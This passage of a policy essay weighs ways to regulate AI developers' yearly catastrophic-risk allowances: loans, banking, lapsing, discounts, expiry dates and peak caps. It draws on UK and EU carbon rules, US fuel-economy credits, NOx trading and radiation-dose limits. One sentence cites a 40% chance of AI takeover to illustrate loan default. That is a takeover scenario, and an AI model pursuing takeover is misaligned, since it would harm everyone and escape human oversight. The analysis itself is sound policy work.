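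Openly relaxing a limit shows the public more clearly than a loan does how much risk it now faces. If a government raises the year 1 ceiling from 0.1% to 0.3% and leaves the later ceilings alone, the all-time total visibly rises from 1% to 1.2%. If it instead grants a loan of 0.2%, the official total stays at 1% even when nobody expects the developer to repay. However, a developer that does expect to repay a loan will think harder before asking for one.

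### What repayment would require

In the standard example, a 0.3% step in year 1 uses that year's 0.1% allowance and a loan of 0.2%. Repaying the loan uses all of the allowance for year 2 (0.09%) and year 3 (0.081%), plus 0.029% from year 4, which leaves 0.044% for the rest of year 4. The developer would therefore have to cause no risk in years 2 and 3. If it has models in operation, it would have to withdraw them and lose the revenue that pays for its staff, computing power and safety research. If those models also cause 0.06% risk in year 1, the loan grows to 0.26%, and repaying it uses all of year 4's allowance and part of year 5's.

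The regulator could let the developer repay more slowly, out of whatever allowance it has left each year. The developer then clears its debt in the first year when the total hazard so far, from the step and from operation, is no more than the sum of the annual ceilings so far. But a developer saving up for the same step must meet the same condition before it can start. So if the step leaves operating hazard unchanged, a borrower clears its debt in the same year that a saver could first take the step.

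With an operating hazard of 0.03% a year, the developer finishes repaying the debt in year 7. With 0.06%, it never does. The debt falls from 0.26% at the end of year 1 to 0.19% in year 5, then grows again as the ceiling keeps falling. A developer that could never save enough for the step can't repay a loan for it either, unless the step itself makes operations safer.

Under unlimited borrowing, the developer at 0.06% would comply with the rules for more than a decade. It could take the step in year 1, keep running its models and put off repaying the debt every year, because only the all-time total of 1% would limit it. By the end of year 11 it would have used 0.96%. Eight months into year 12 it would reach the 1% limit and have to switch off all its models for good. It is hard to imagine the regulator enforcing that shutdown after customers had relied on the models for years.

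### Default

A company that borrows allowance repays it only if the step it takes doesn't end in catastrophe. After a catastrophe, there may be no regulator left to collect the debt, and a fine would mean nothing to the company. For a single step with a 0.3% chance of catastrophe, this barely changes the company's calculation, because there is still a 99.7% chance that the debt will fall due. The effect is much larger at the level of risk the AI Futures Project discusses. If the transition to very capable AI carries a 40% chance of takeover, a company that can postpone repayment until afterwards has at least a 40% chance of never repaying.

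When hazards are small, ordinary causes of default matter more. The developer may go bankrupt, or a new government may forgive the debt. The regulator may also decide that switching off a widely used model would do more damage than leaving the debt unpaid.

Let L be the loan and p the probability of repayment. Borrowing adds L to hazard now and on average removes p × L later, so it raises expected total hazard by (1 − p) × L. The table applies this to a loan of 0.2%. The last column gives L/p, the repayment the regulator would have to demand to keep the expected total at 1%.

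| Probability of repayment | Expected increase in hazard | Expected all-time total | Repayment needed to offset the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00% | 0.20% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 1.02% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 1.10% | 0.40% |
| 20% | 0.16% | 1.16% | 1.00% |
| 0% | 0.20% | 1.20% | No amount is enough |

Asking for more than the original loan soon becomes self-defeating. To repay 0.4%, the developer would have to cause no risk in years 2 to 6, and it is more likely to default on that than on two years without risk. The probability of repayment then falls below 50%, so 0.4% is no longer enough. If the probability were 20%, the regulator would need to ask for 1%, which is more than all the allowances after year 1 combined.

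Collateral might work better. The developer could deposit money or hand over control of some of its computing power, and forfeit the collateral if it missed a repayment. That would make default less likely, but money would not offset the hazard the developer had already caused. The only fully secure arrangement is saving, in which the developer gives up allowance before it takes the step.

### Why companies would borrow too much

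Companies might borrow more than is good for everyone else even if they always repaid. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, found that if companies could move permits freely between periods, in many cases they would pollute more than is best for society in early periods and less in later ones.

In Rubin's earlier model, a company will accept a more expensive cut later to put one off now, because it discounts future costs. If a tonne of pollution does the same damage in either year, society would prefer that the company cut until removing the last tonne costs the same in both years. One-for-one borrowing lets the company delay its cuts instead, so the damage comes too early.

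The strength of the effect depends on the discount rate. In the earlier example, a developer had to reduce its hazard by 0.02 percentage points in year 1 and 0.08 in year 10. At a discount rate of 4% a year, it chose to save. At any rate above about 17%, it would borrow, and at 30% its cheapest plan is to cut less than 0.01 points in year 1 and more than 0.09 in year 10. A company that thinks a few months' lead could decide who wins the whole market may well behave as if its discount rate were that high.

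Kling and Rubin's remedy, which they call modified banking, replaces one-for-one transfers with an exchange rate between years, so that a borrower repays with interest. At 30% a year over nine years, the developer would repay 1.3⁹, or about 10.6, units for each unit it borrowed. If it borrowed 0.01% from year 10, it would give back 0.106%, nearly three times that year's ceiling. At that interest rate, it would gain nothing by delaying its cuts.

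The same exchange rate would make savings grow. A developer that saved 0.01% of risk in year 1 could use it to cause 0.106% in year 10, so the all-time total would no longer be fixed at 1%. This may be acceptable for pollution if the timing of the damage matters enough, but it would defeat the purpose of a finite limit on catastrophic risk. A regulator could avoid the problem by applying the exchange rate to loans but not to savings.

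Taking a catastrophic risk early does less harm than never repaying the loan. If the developer repays its 0.2% loan out of years 2, 3 and 4, it has brought that risk forward by one to three years. Averaged over all outcomes, each person alive loses 0.0034 years of life, or a little over a day. If the developer never repays, someone with 40 years left to live loses 0.2% of them on average, or 29 days. The first figure leaves out any safety research that would have made the step less dangerous a few years later, so the true gap is probably narrower. Even so, a regulator should worry more about the probability of repayment than about the interest rate.

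### Small and short loans in Britain and the EU

The UK's Climate Change Act 2008 allows only a little borrowing. The Act sets a carbon budget for each five-year period, and the government may move up to 1% of the next budget into the current one after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The budget for 2033 to 2037 is 965 million tonnes, so the government could add at most 9.65 million tonnes to the 1,725 million for 2028 to 2032, an increase of about 0.6%. If the country exceeds a budget anyway, ministers must publish plans to make up for it in later periods, but nobody pays a fine. The UK met its first three budgets, which ran to 2022, without needing to borrow.

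In the EU's carbon market, companies can in effect borrow for a year, although the rules do not call it borrowing. Governments issue each year's free allowances before companies have to hand in allowances for the previous year. Until 2023, governments had to issue them by 28 February and companies had to hand theirs in by 30 April. Since 2024, the deadlines have been 30 June and 30 September.

A factory that emitted 110 tonnes in 2025 but had only 100 allowances could cover the gap with ten of the next 100, if it received them by June 2026. That would leave 90 for its 2026 emissions, and it could cover any shortfall the same way in 2027. The factory can therefore roll the loan over from year to year, but only within a trading period, so allowances issued from 2031 onward will not cover 2030 emissions. Most electricity generators have to buy their allowances, so they have little or no free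 allocation to borrow from.

The EU also fines a company €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of emissions its allowances don't cover, and the company still owes the missing allowances. The EU can enforce this because companies report their emissions after they happen and an accredited verifier checks the figures. An AI developer's debt would instead be based on a forecast of risk.

### The American fuel-economy loans that lost their penalty

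US fuel-economy law gives borrowers more time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets an average mileage that each manufacturer's new vehicles must reach. A manufacturer that beats the standard earns credits, which it can carry forward up to five model years or back up to three. A manufacturer that falls short can in effect borrow by filing a plan to earn the missing credits over the next three model years and carry them back. Traditionally, it paid a penalty if it failed to earn them.

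Harvard EELP's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* explains that manufacturers are penalized for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which they miss the standard. According to NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy*, the agency decided in July 2019 to keep the rate at $5.50 per vehicle. In January 2021 it planned to raise the rate to $14 starting with model year 2022, and in March 2022 it restored the increase starting with model year 2019. A manufacturer that missed the standard by one mile per gallon on a million vehicles would owe $55 million at the lower rate and $140 million at the higher one. The penalty for not repaying a loan could therefore more than double while the loan was outstanding.

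The budget act of July 2025 cut the maximum penalty for missing the fuel economy standards to $0.00. Gibson Dunn's legal analysis, *NHTSA Proposes Overhaul of Fuel Economy Standards*, says this made the market for credits "a nullity". A manufacturer no longer had a reason to buy credits from a competitor, and by the same logic it had no financial reason to earn them to repay a loan. InsideEVs' *The Feds Just Let Carmakers Off The Hook For Years Of Fuel Economy Fines* reports that NHTSA wrote to manufacturers waiving penalties back to model year 2022. A company that borrowed in that model year had until model year 2025 to repay, so the penalty was removed just as the debt was coming due.

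In September 2026 the government also lowered the standards. NHTSA now expects new vehicles to average about 34.9 miles per gallon by model year 2031, down from 50.4 under the previous rules, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration cuts mileage rules for cars, light trucks* (2026). The final rule, NHTSA's *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), covers model years back to 2022, including cars already sold. When a regulator lowers the standard for a past year, any debt from that year shrinks. As of late 2026, manufacturers still have standards to meet, but a manufacturer that fails to repay its debt owes no penalty. Law360's *NHTSA Fuel Economy Regs Overhaul Crushes EV Ambitions* cites experts who expect environmental groups to challenge the new standards in court, even though the standards seem inconsequential without penalties.

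The repeal was part of a wider reversal of policy on electric cars, not a result of borrowing, and manufacturers without debts gained from it too. But it shows how quickly a change of government can cancel a debt that exists only in regulation. It also suggests that companies with large savings have a reason to defend the rules, because they lose those savings if the government scraps the programme, while companies in debt have a reason to lobby against them.

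A regulator of AI risk could copy the British or European limits to keep its losses from default small. Under the British limit, a developer could borrow 1% of year 2's ceiling, which is 0.0009%. Even borrowing the whole year 2 allowance would raise the limit for year 1 to only 0.19%, which is too little for the 0.3% step, and would leave the developer no allowance for year 2. Loans small enough to be safe would therefore help little with the large early steps that make borrowing attractive.

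## The case for letting unused allowance lapse each year

A regulator that refuses all loans must still decide what happens to allowance that a cautious developer leaves unused. Under free saving, it accumulates. In the standard example, a developer that causes no hazard for ten years has saved 0.651%, while the ceiling for year 11 is 0.035%. The developer could then lawfully cause a hazard of 0.686% in year 11, about twenty times the ceiling.

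| Years with no hazard | Bank | Next year's own ceiling | Most the developer may cause next year | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100% | 0.090% | 0.190% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.410% | 0.059% | 0.469% | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.651% | 0.035% | 0.686% | 20 |
| 15 | 0.794% | 0.021% | 0.815% | 40 |

A developer that keeps saving its allowance may cause a growing multiple of the annual ceiling, because its savings grow while the ceiling shrinks. After n years of using none of its allowance, it may cause 10/0.9ⁿ − 9 times the ceiling in the next year. A developer whose models cause 0.03% risk a year still saves 0.351% over ten years, so it may cause 0.386% in year 11, which is eleven times that year's ceiling. If unused allowance lapses, neither developer may cause more than 0.035% that year.

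### What a yearly limit adds to a total

Free saving and separate ceilings both keep the all-time total within 1%, but separate ceilings also limit every single year.

The difference matters most if the hazard estimates are wrong. Suppose the assessor underestimates hazard by a factor of five and needs a year's experience with a new model to discover the error. A developer that used its full allowance in year 11 under separate ceilings would cause a true hazard of 0.17% before the regulator could step in, whereas one that spent allowance banked over ten years would cause 3.4%. This advantage depends on somebody discovering the error, because otherwise a developer could cause a true hazard of 5% over all time under either rule.

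A falling ceiling also lets the public know that developers may cause less risk this year than last. Once developers have saved allowance, the risk they may lawfully cause in year 11 can exceed the announced 0.035%. To work out the actual limit, a citizen or legislator would need to know how much each developer had saved. Several developers might also use their saved allowance in the same year, for instance because a new training method made a large step attractive to all of them.

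Finally, separate annual ceilings are easier to check. An inspector compares one year's estimate with that year's ceiling. If unused allowance can be saved, the inspector has to rely on every estimate since year 1, including some that earlier assessors made with older methods for models that no longer exist.

### The dose bank for radiation workers

US rules once let people who work with radioactive material save unused radiation dose allowance for later years, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ended this in 1991.

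The case is a close parallel because the NRC assumed that the chance of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. On that assumption, a worker's risk depends only on total dose, however it is spread across years, just as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends only on cumulative hazard. If only the total mattered, the NRC would have had no reason to stop workers from saving unused allowance.

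The old rule limited a worker's cumulative dose to 5 rem for every year since the age of 18, or 5(N − 18) rem at age N. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm and equals 10 millisieverts (mSv). A worker with unused allowance from earlier years could receive up to 3 rem a quarter, or 12 rem a year.

A worker who starts at 18 and receives 2 rem a year until the age of 30 has received 24 rem, against a cumulative limit of 5 × 12 = 60 rem, which leaves 36 rem unused. If the worker then moves to a job with a dose of 12 rem a year, each year uses the 5 rem that the formula adds and 7 rem of the savings, so the savings last five years. At 35 the worker has received 84 rem, against a limit of 85.

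Under the formula, the allowance built up with age rather than years of work, so a person who took a first radiation job at 30 had the full 60 rem available and could receive 12 rem a year for eight years. By the 1990 estimates, each year at 12 rem would have added about 0.48 percentage points to their chance of dying from cancer, compared with 0.2 for a year at 5 rem.

### Why the regulators closed the bank

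The change began with the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists whose advice shapes radiation law in most countries. In 1977 it recommended a system of annual limits, including 5 rem for workers. The NRC adopted most of that system in a final rule published in the Federal Register (1991). The NRC wanted its standards to reflect newer science and to match both the ICRP's advice and guidance that President Reagan had approved in 1987.

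The NRC expected that ending the bank would lower the average annual dose of the most exposed workers, because under a plain annual limit a worker who receives less than 5 rem in a year can't use the difference later. In a related argument about exceptional doses, it said it preferred spreading a worker's dose more evenly over a lifetime to allowing much of it within a short time.

The change placed little burden on employers. Most commenters supported it because companies had already been keeping doses below 5 rem a year for some time. In 1987, about 97% of workers in four of the industries with the highest potential exposure received less than 2 rem.

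One commenter objected that the new rules would permit a higher lifetime dose than the old ones. From age 18 to 65, the old formula allowed 5 × 47 = 235 rem. The new annual limit allowed the same 235 rem, plus 25 for special jobs, for a total of 260. The NRC replied that the commenter was assuming somebody would receive the maximum in every year of a working life. It accepted a higher theoretical total because it expected lower doses in practice. A regulator of AI risk that lets unused allowance lapse makes a similar judgement about how developers will behave, but it doesn't have to accept a higher theoretical total.

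Some commenters wanted an explicit lifetime limit as well. The US Environmental Protection Agency had proposed one of 100 rem in 1981 and later withdrew it. The NRC rejected the idea because an annual limit already restricts lifetime dose, and because workers who had used up a lifetime limit might struggle to find another job in their profession. The second reason doesn't apply to AI, because a developer that has used up its share of a finite risk budget is supposed to stop.

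Scientists' estimates of the danger of radiation also rose while workers were allowed to save unused dose. The ICRP's 1977 recommendations implied 1.25 fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem that workers received. By 1990, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences put the figure at about 4. By that estimate, a rem saved in 1977 was about three times as dangerous as the ICRP's figure had implied. A regulator can respond by lowering future annual limits, but if workers hold large savings measured in rem, it must also cancel part of them or accept the extra risk.

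### Closing the books each year

The end of the dose bank made records much less important. Under the old rules, an employer that couldn't find a new worker's dose for an earlier period had to assume the worker had received the maximum. Since the change, a gap affects only the current year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1991) gave the example of an experienced worker who joins a company on 1 July without any records. The company has to assume the worker has already used half of the year's 5 rem, so it can allow only 2.5 rem until the records arrive.

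Employers still had to look for workers' cumulative dose records, mainly because the federal guidance of 1987 recommended it. Since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Occupational Dose Records, Labeling Containers, and the Total Effective Dose Equivalent* (2007), they have had to do so only for workers they authorise to receive an exceptional dose.

Some radioactive material stays in the body for decades, which makes it difficult to treat each year separately. The NRC decided to count the whole dose a worker will receive over the next 50 years in the year the material enters the body. Several commenters objected that many workers won't live another 50 years. The NRC answered that counting each year's dose as the worker receives it would need complicated bookkeeping. It would also be unfair to later employers, who would have to restrict a worker because of exposure that a previous employer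 had permitted.

An AI regulator would face the same problem with models that developers can't recall. Suppose a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, and the assessor expects it to cause a hazard of 0.01% a year for five years. The regulator could count all 0.05% against the developer's ceiling for the year of release. Otherwise the developer could use most of its ceiling each year on new releases while the hazard from old ones accumulated, until the total exceeded a later year's ceiling and the developer had no way to bring it back down.

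Radiation regulators had better records than an AI regulator is likely to have. Employers measure most doses with a badge or a medical test, and 1 rem on an old record still means roughly what it meant at the time. Even so, the ICRP revised its method of calculating doses in 1990. It advised against correcting earlier figures and considered it acceptable to add old and new ones together. If an AI regulator let unused allowance carry over for ten years, it would have to add up forecasts of an event that has never happened, from assessors whose methods had probably changed far more.

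### Averaging over five years

The ICRP itself moved away from strictly separate years. Its *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*, adopted that November in response to the higher estimates of cancer risk, lowered the limit for workers to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years. A worker may receive up to 50 mSv in any one of those years. The ICRP used an average to leave some flexibility from year to year.

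A worker who receives 10 mSv a year for four years has used 40 of the 100 mSv that the five-year average allows. That leaves 60 mSv, but the worker can receive only 50 in the fifth year because of the yearly maximum. Someone who receives 50 mSv in each of the first two years can receive nothing for the next three. If a country counts in fixed five-year blocks, any unused allowance lapses at the end of each block.

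Relative to the average dose, the ICRP's rule allows yearly peaks at least as high as the old American dose bank did. The dose bank let a worker receive 12 rem in a year, or 2.4 times the normal 5, and the ICRP's rule permits 2.5 times the average. But the ICRP's rule limits how long a worker can save and how long high doses can last. Under the old formula, a worker could save for decades and then receive more than twice the normal dose for five or even eight years in a row, whereas two years at the ICRP's maximum use up the whole five-year allowance.

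The ICRP later noted that nearly all countries had written its 1990 limits into national law, but the United States kept its separate annual limit of 5 rem. The NRC did not consider further cuts urgent because actual doses were already well below the limit.

The United States may now move closer to the rest of the world. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, would let workers exceed certain annual limits if their employers take specified precautions and keep the total dose over several years within an additional limit. McDermott (2026) reported in July that the agency expected to complete its new radiation rules within months (*As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*).

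The radiation precedent is strong evidence against lifelong banking. Regulators abandoned the practice even though they thought total dose determined cancer risk, and even though the old rule already limited withdrawals to 2.4 times the normal annual dose. Free saving in the standard example has no such limit and permits twenty times the ceiling after ten unused years. But the precedent gives little support for banning every transfer between years, since most countries chose to average doses over five years.

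The parallel with radiation limits is imperfect in two ways, one weakening the case for lapsing and the other strengthening it. Scientists had some reason to think that radiation does less harm per rem when people receive it slowly, which favours spreading out the dose, but this reason doesn't apply to AI risk. However, a worker's annual radiation limit stays the same for life, while a ceiling on AI risk falls every year, so old savings grow relative to the limit they can be used to exceed.

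### Too tight for large steps or too loose in ordinary years

Supporters of saving reply that no single set of annual ceilings can suit both ordinary and exceptional years. In the standard example, separate ceilings never permit a step with a hazard of 0.3%. To allow that step in year 1, the regulator would have to set the first ceiling at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, which raises the all-time total to 3%. To allow it as late as year 5, the regulator would have to set the first ceiling at 0.46%, which raises the total to 4.6%. A developer that creates a hazard of 0.06% a year by running its current models would then have several times the allowance it needed in each of those early years, and little reason to reduce its hazard.

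Separate annual ceilings rule out some large steps. Their defenders can accept this if developers can split those steps into smaller ones, or if one large step is worse than several small ones with the same total risk.

The NRC instead kept the annual limit and created a separate allowance for rare jobs, which it called planned special exposures. A worker may receive up to 5 rem a year from these jobs on top of the normal 5, and no more than 25 rem from them in a lifetime. The ICRP had suggested up to 10 rem in a year, but the NRC thought that was too much at once. Any dose from such a job counts against the 25 rem, even if it would have fitted within the normal limit, so employers have no reason to use the special allowance for routine work. Employers must also report each planned special exposure to the NRC within 30 days.

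The NRC also removed a proposed exception for workers who had already exceeded the annual limit. The draft would have let them receive another 1 rem a quarter, to protect their jobs, but a commenter pointed out that workers close to the limit could then gain by deliberately going over it.

A regulator of AI risk could set aside a special allowance without raising the total. It could start the annual ceilings at 0.07%, so that they add up to 0.7%, and keep the other 0.3% for one step that it approves in advance. Unlike banked allowance, this reserve wouldn't grow with each low-risk year. But the lower ceilings would make ordinary years tighter, and the developer that causes 0.06% a year would breach the ceiling in year 3 instead of year 6. The regulator might also attach so many conditions to the reserve that nobody used it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now describes its conditions for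 planned special exposures as burdensome, which is one reason it wants to allow averaging over several years.

The other half of the reply is that a ceiling high enough for large steps is too loose the rest of the time. Radiation protection has an answer to this as well. Besides staying below the limit, employers have had to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. In 1991 the NRC credited ALARA with keeping average doses well below the limit, but the dose bank was still in effect in the years it was describing, so those figures don't show how well the principle works when unused dose lapses. A similar duty on AI developers might still weaken the incentive to use up an expiring allowance.

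But ALARA depends on someone deciding what is reasonable, and the NRC now wants to remove the principle. The agency argues that employers can't tell when they have done enough and that inspectors may enforce the principle inconsistently. It values avoiding 1 rem of dose to one person at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, and says that companies generally use much higher figures. McDermott reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity without lowering safety standards. For AI, inspectors would have to decide whether another month of safety testing was reasonable when assessors might disagree widely about how much hazard it removed. If inspectors couldn't enforce such a duty, a ceiling high enough to allow a 0.3% step would do little to restrain a developer in years when it took no large step.

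## The case for limited saving: discounts, expiry dates and peak caps

A regulator can let developers save unused allowance but limit how much they save, how long they keep it, or how fast they use it. This is a middle course between letting allowance lapse every December and letting developers keep it indefinitely. Modest savings reward caution and leave room for an unusual year, but large savings can let a developer far exceed the ceiling. For example, ten unused years can let a developer cause a 0.686% risk in year 11, against a ceiling of 0.035%.

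Air-pollution regulators in the United States and Europe have dealt with the same problem since the 1990s, and their rules are specific enough to try out on year 11.

### Two saved allowances for one ton

In 1999 a group of northeastern US states began to cap emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form smog in sunlight. The cap applied to power plants and other large combustion sources from May to September. Each allowance covered one ton, and companies could save any they didn't use. The states worried that in a hot summer, power plants would run hard to meet electricity demand, use years of saved allowances, and push emissions above the cap in the weather that produces the worst smog.

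Their answer was a rule called progressive flow control. According to EPA's *Progressive Flow Control in the OTC NOx Budget Program* (2004), it took effect whenever the region's saved allowances exceeded 10% of the season's budget, the total the cap allowed. The states based the 10% on how much extra fossil-fuel power they might need if nuclear plants were out of service. The programme's administrator divided 10% of the budget by the region's total saved allowances to get the share of each source's saved allowances that could each cover a full ton. A source could use the rest, but had to give up two allowances for each ton.

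Suppose the budget is 100,000 tons and the bank is 25,000. The share of saved allowances that can be used one for one is 10% of the budget divided by the bank, or 10,000/25,000 = 40%. A source with 1,000 saved allowances can use 400 of them one for one and the other 600 at two for one, so its saved allowances cover 400 + 300 = 700 tons.

More generally, if the budget is A and the bank is B, all sources together can use their savings to cover 0.1A + (B − 0.1A)/2 tons, or B/2 + 0.05A. In the example, that is 17,500 tons instead of 25,000. Each extra allowance in the bank permits another half ton, so the rule slows the growth of a possible surge but does not cap it.

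The rule does little in year 11 of the standard example. A tenth of the ceiling is 0.0035%, so almost the whole bank of 0.651% counts at half value. The developer can cover 0.327% with its savings and may cause 0.362% in total, about ten times the ceiling. By year 20 the total would be 0.447%, or 33 times that year's much lower ceiling.

The discount reduces the all-time total. A developer that uses its whole bank in year 11 gives up 0.324% of allowance without causing any hazard, so its maximum all-time total falls from 1% to 0.676%. It can't avoid this loss by spending slowly, because only a tenth of each year's ceiling counts at full value and the ceiling keeps falling. A developer that knows its savings will be worth about half has less reason to save.

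### How the discount performed

The discount applied in every season from 2000 to 2002, and the bank grew throughout.

| Season | Saved allowances at the start | Share usable one for one | Allowances used at two for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 43,585 | 50% | 1,822 |
| 2001 | 60,589 | 36% | 9,874 |
| 2002 | 78,746 | 27% | 14,809 |

By the end of 2002 the bank had reached 94,163 allowances, over 40% of a season's budget. Yet emissions stayed below the budget every season, and the surge that the states had feared never happened. EPA did not credit the discount for this, because it thought too many other things had changed in those years.

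Companies used 26,505 allowances at half value even though the region had allowances to spare. They used about 90% of these because the allowances were about to become worthless. A larger federal programme replaced the state one in 2003, and the states had announced that certain saved allowances would not count towards it. The other 2,600 or so were less than 0.5% of all the allowances that companies surrendered in those three seasons.

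Even those 2,600 show a fault in the design. Saved allowances sold for about $150 to $250 less than new ones. If a new allowance cost $1,000, a plant could sell two saved ones for at least $750 each, buy a new one, and be at least $500 better off than if it had surrendered both for one ton. The discount therefore fell mostly on plants for which trading wasn't worth the trouble. Half of the transactions involved about six allowances or fewer. Industrial plants, which had less trading experience than power companies, produced nearly 6% of emissions but accounted for about a quarter of the 2,600.

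Critics also objected that companies couldn't plan around the discount. It depended on how much everyone in the region had saved, so a company learned the rate only after deciding how many of its own allowances to save. And smog forms over hours, while the rule worked on a whole season. On the hottest days a power plant would run at full output whatever its saved allowances were worth.

The federal programme kept the discount until 2008. Napolitano, Stevens and two other officials at the EPA, which ran the programme, concluded in *The NOx Budget Trading Program* (2007) that the discount added very little to the programme's effectiveness and was confusing and difficult. In the final season, only 22% of saved allowances counted at full value, but the rule removed just 1,329 extra allowances, out of more than 480,000 surrendered. Emissions were 9% below the cap that year, so hardly any companies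 needed to use their savings.

This record is weak evidence about discounts in general, because companies never tried to use a large part of the bank at once. It is better evidence of what happens when programmes change. In 2009 EPA moved 275,367 saved allowances into a third programme, where companies could use them one for one with no time limit. These allowances equalled nearly half of the new programme's cap for a season, and companies had saved them under a restriction on their use that no longer applied. A regulator of AI risk could face the same problem if a later government kept developers' savings but dropped the limits on using them.

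### Shrinking the bank every year

EPA tried something stricter in its Good Neighbor Plan of 2023, which covered 23 states whose pollution drifts into other states. Each year it would cancel any saved allowances above a limit, rather than discount them when companies used them. According to EPA's *Ask CAMD* (2023), a set of slides for power companies, the limit was 21% of the combined state budgets from 2024 to 2029, and 10.5% from 2030. If total savings exceeded the limit, EPA would cut the saved allowances in every account by the same proportion to bring the total down to the limit.

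The first cut was due in August 2024. In April, EPA's *Information Regarding Allowances Used in Cross-State Air Pollution Rule (CSAPR) Trading Programs* (2024) estimated that companies would hold 38,545 saved allowances when the limit was 12,605. Each account would keep about 33% of its savings, so a plant with 1,000 saved allowances would keep 328.

In the standard example, a limit of 21% would leave a developer with at most 0.0073% of saved allowance in year 11. The developer could then cause a risk of 0.042% that year, only 1.2 times the ceiling. A limit this low is close to letting unused allowance lapse, and it has much the same effect on the incentive to be careful.

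The incentive is weaker still when only a few companies take part. Suppose three AI developers have each saved 100 units and the regulator limits the combined bank to 98. Each keeps about 33. If one saves another ten units, its share rises to 110/310 of 98, or about 35, a gain of about two units, which its rivals lose. In a programme with hundreds of power plants, saving the same ten units would have added just over three. A developer that held the whole bank would gain nothing. An AI regulator that wanted to limit the bank would therefore do better to give each developer its own limit. EPA considered limits for individual sources when it designed its first NOx programme in the 1990s, but preferred a regional rule because it thought this preserved more of the benefits of saving.

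The Good Neighbor Plan didn't last long enough to test any of this. On 27 June 2024, five weeks before the first cut was due, the Supreme Court suspended it for the states and companies that had asked for a stay. The Court thought EPA had probably failed to answer comments about how the plan would work if some states dropped out. EPA's *Federal Good Neighbor Plan for the 2015 Ozone National Ambient Air Quality* (2024) extended the suspension to everyone else, moved the power plants back to an older trading programme and let them convert their saved 2021–2023 allowances one for one.

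In May 2025 a federal appeals court put the remaining lawsuits on hold while EPA reconsidered the Good Neighbor Plan. Rao (2025), one of the judges, noted that EPA intended to finish any replacement by autumn 2026. The agency took its first step in January 2026 by proposing to approve eight states' own plans. In March 2026, EPA's *Interstate Transport for the 2015 Ozone NAAQS* still listed the Good Neighbor Plan as suspended.

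Although the Court's objection was unrelated to saving, companies that expected to lose two thirds of their savings in August could convert them at full value in December. This is another reason to doubt that a limit on saving will remain in force for as long as companies hold the savings.

### Holding back new allowances in Europe

The EU took a third approach, which leaves companies' savings alone and reduces the supply of new allowances. Companies in its carbon market gained the right to save allowances in 2008. A recession then cut industrial output while the supply of allowances stayed fixed, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus had reached about 2.1 billion allowances, more than companies needed for a year, and the price had fallen below €5 a tonne.

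The EU responded with the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. Each year the European Commission counts the allowances in circulation. Under rules that took effect in 2024, if there are more than 1,096 million, it withholds 24% of the number in circulation from the coming auctions and places them in the reserve. If there are between 833 million and 1,096 million, it withholds only the excess over 833 million. If there are fewer than 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million. The EU also decided to limit how many allowances the reserve could hold, and at the start of 2023 it cancelled about 2.5 billion of them.

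Under this system, a company keeps all the allowances it has saved, and they probably become more valuable as new ones grow scarce. This preserves the reward for cutting emissions early, but companies that still have to buy allowances bear the cost.

An AI regulator could copy the idea by reducing each year's new allowance by 24% of the bank. In the standard example, the bank of a developer that never caused any hazard would grow more and more slowly and level off at 0.242% in year 6. From year 7 the reduction would be larger than the ceiling, so the developer would receive no new allowance. In year 11 it could cause a hazard of 0.242%, about seven times the ceiling. This limit is tighter than the one set by the two-for-one discount, but the developer could still use its whole bank in a single year.

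The idea also works badly when there are only a few competing developers. If one of three developers builds up a large bank and the regulator cuts new allowance for all three, the other two lose allowance because their competitor was careful. If the regulator cuts only the saver's new allowance, it discourages the caution it wanted to reward.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how many years' allowance a developer can combine. US fuel-economy credits, for example, expire after five model years. If saved AI risk allowance expired after three years, a developer in year 11 could use what it had saved in years 8, 9 and 10:

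0.048% + 0.043% + 0.039% = 0.130%

Adding the year's own 0.035% gives 0.164%, or 4.7 times the ceiling. From year 4 onwards the multiple stays the same, because the bank shrinks at the same rate as the ceiling. An expiry date therefore suits a falling ceiling better than the two-for-one discount, under which the multiple keeps growing.

How much a developer can save depends on which allowance it uses first. Suppose its models cause a hazard of 0.03% a year. If it must use each year's new allowance before its savings, it brings only 0.040% of savings into year 11 and may cause 0.074% that year. If it can use the oldest allowance first, it covers year 10's hazard with allowance from year 7 that was about to expire, and saves all of year 10's allowance. Having done the same in years 8 and 9, it enters year 11 with the full 0.130%, as if it had caused no hazard in the last three years. A regulator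 that wants the bank to reflect recent caution must therefore require developers to use new allowance first.

The northeastern power companies behaved in much this way. Allowances issued in 1999 were due to expire at the end of the 2002 season, and companies used more than 13,300 of them at half value, leaving fewer than 600. Total emissions stayed below the budget, so companies seem to have used the old allowances largely in place of newer ones they could still use in later seasons, rather than to emit more.

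AI developers might do the same, in which case an expiry date would do less harm than the year-end rush in government spending suggests. But a developer with no newer allowance left to protect would still have to use its oldest savings or lose them. An expiry date postpones that choice by three years and spreads it out, since only one year's savings expire at a time.

### Peak caps

A peak cap addresses the regulator's main worry most directly, because it limits the risk a developer may cause in one year, however much allowance it has saved. With a cap of three times the ceiling, a developer may cause at most 0.105% risk in year 11. To reach that cap, it would use 0.035% of new allowance and 0.070% of savings, leaving 0.582% saved.

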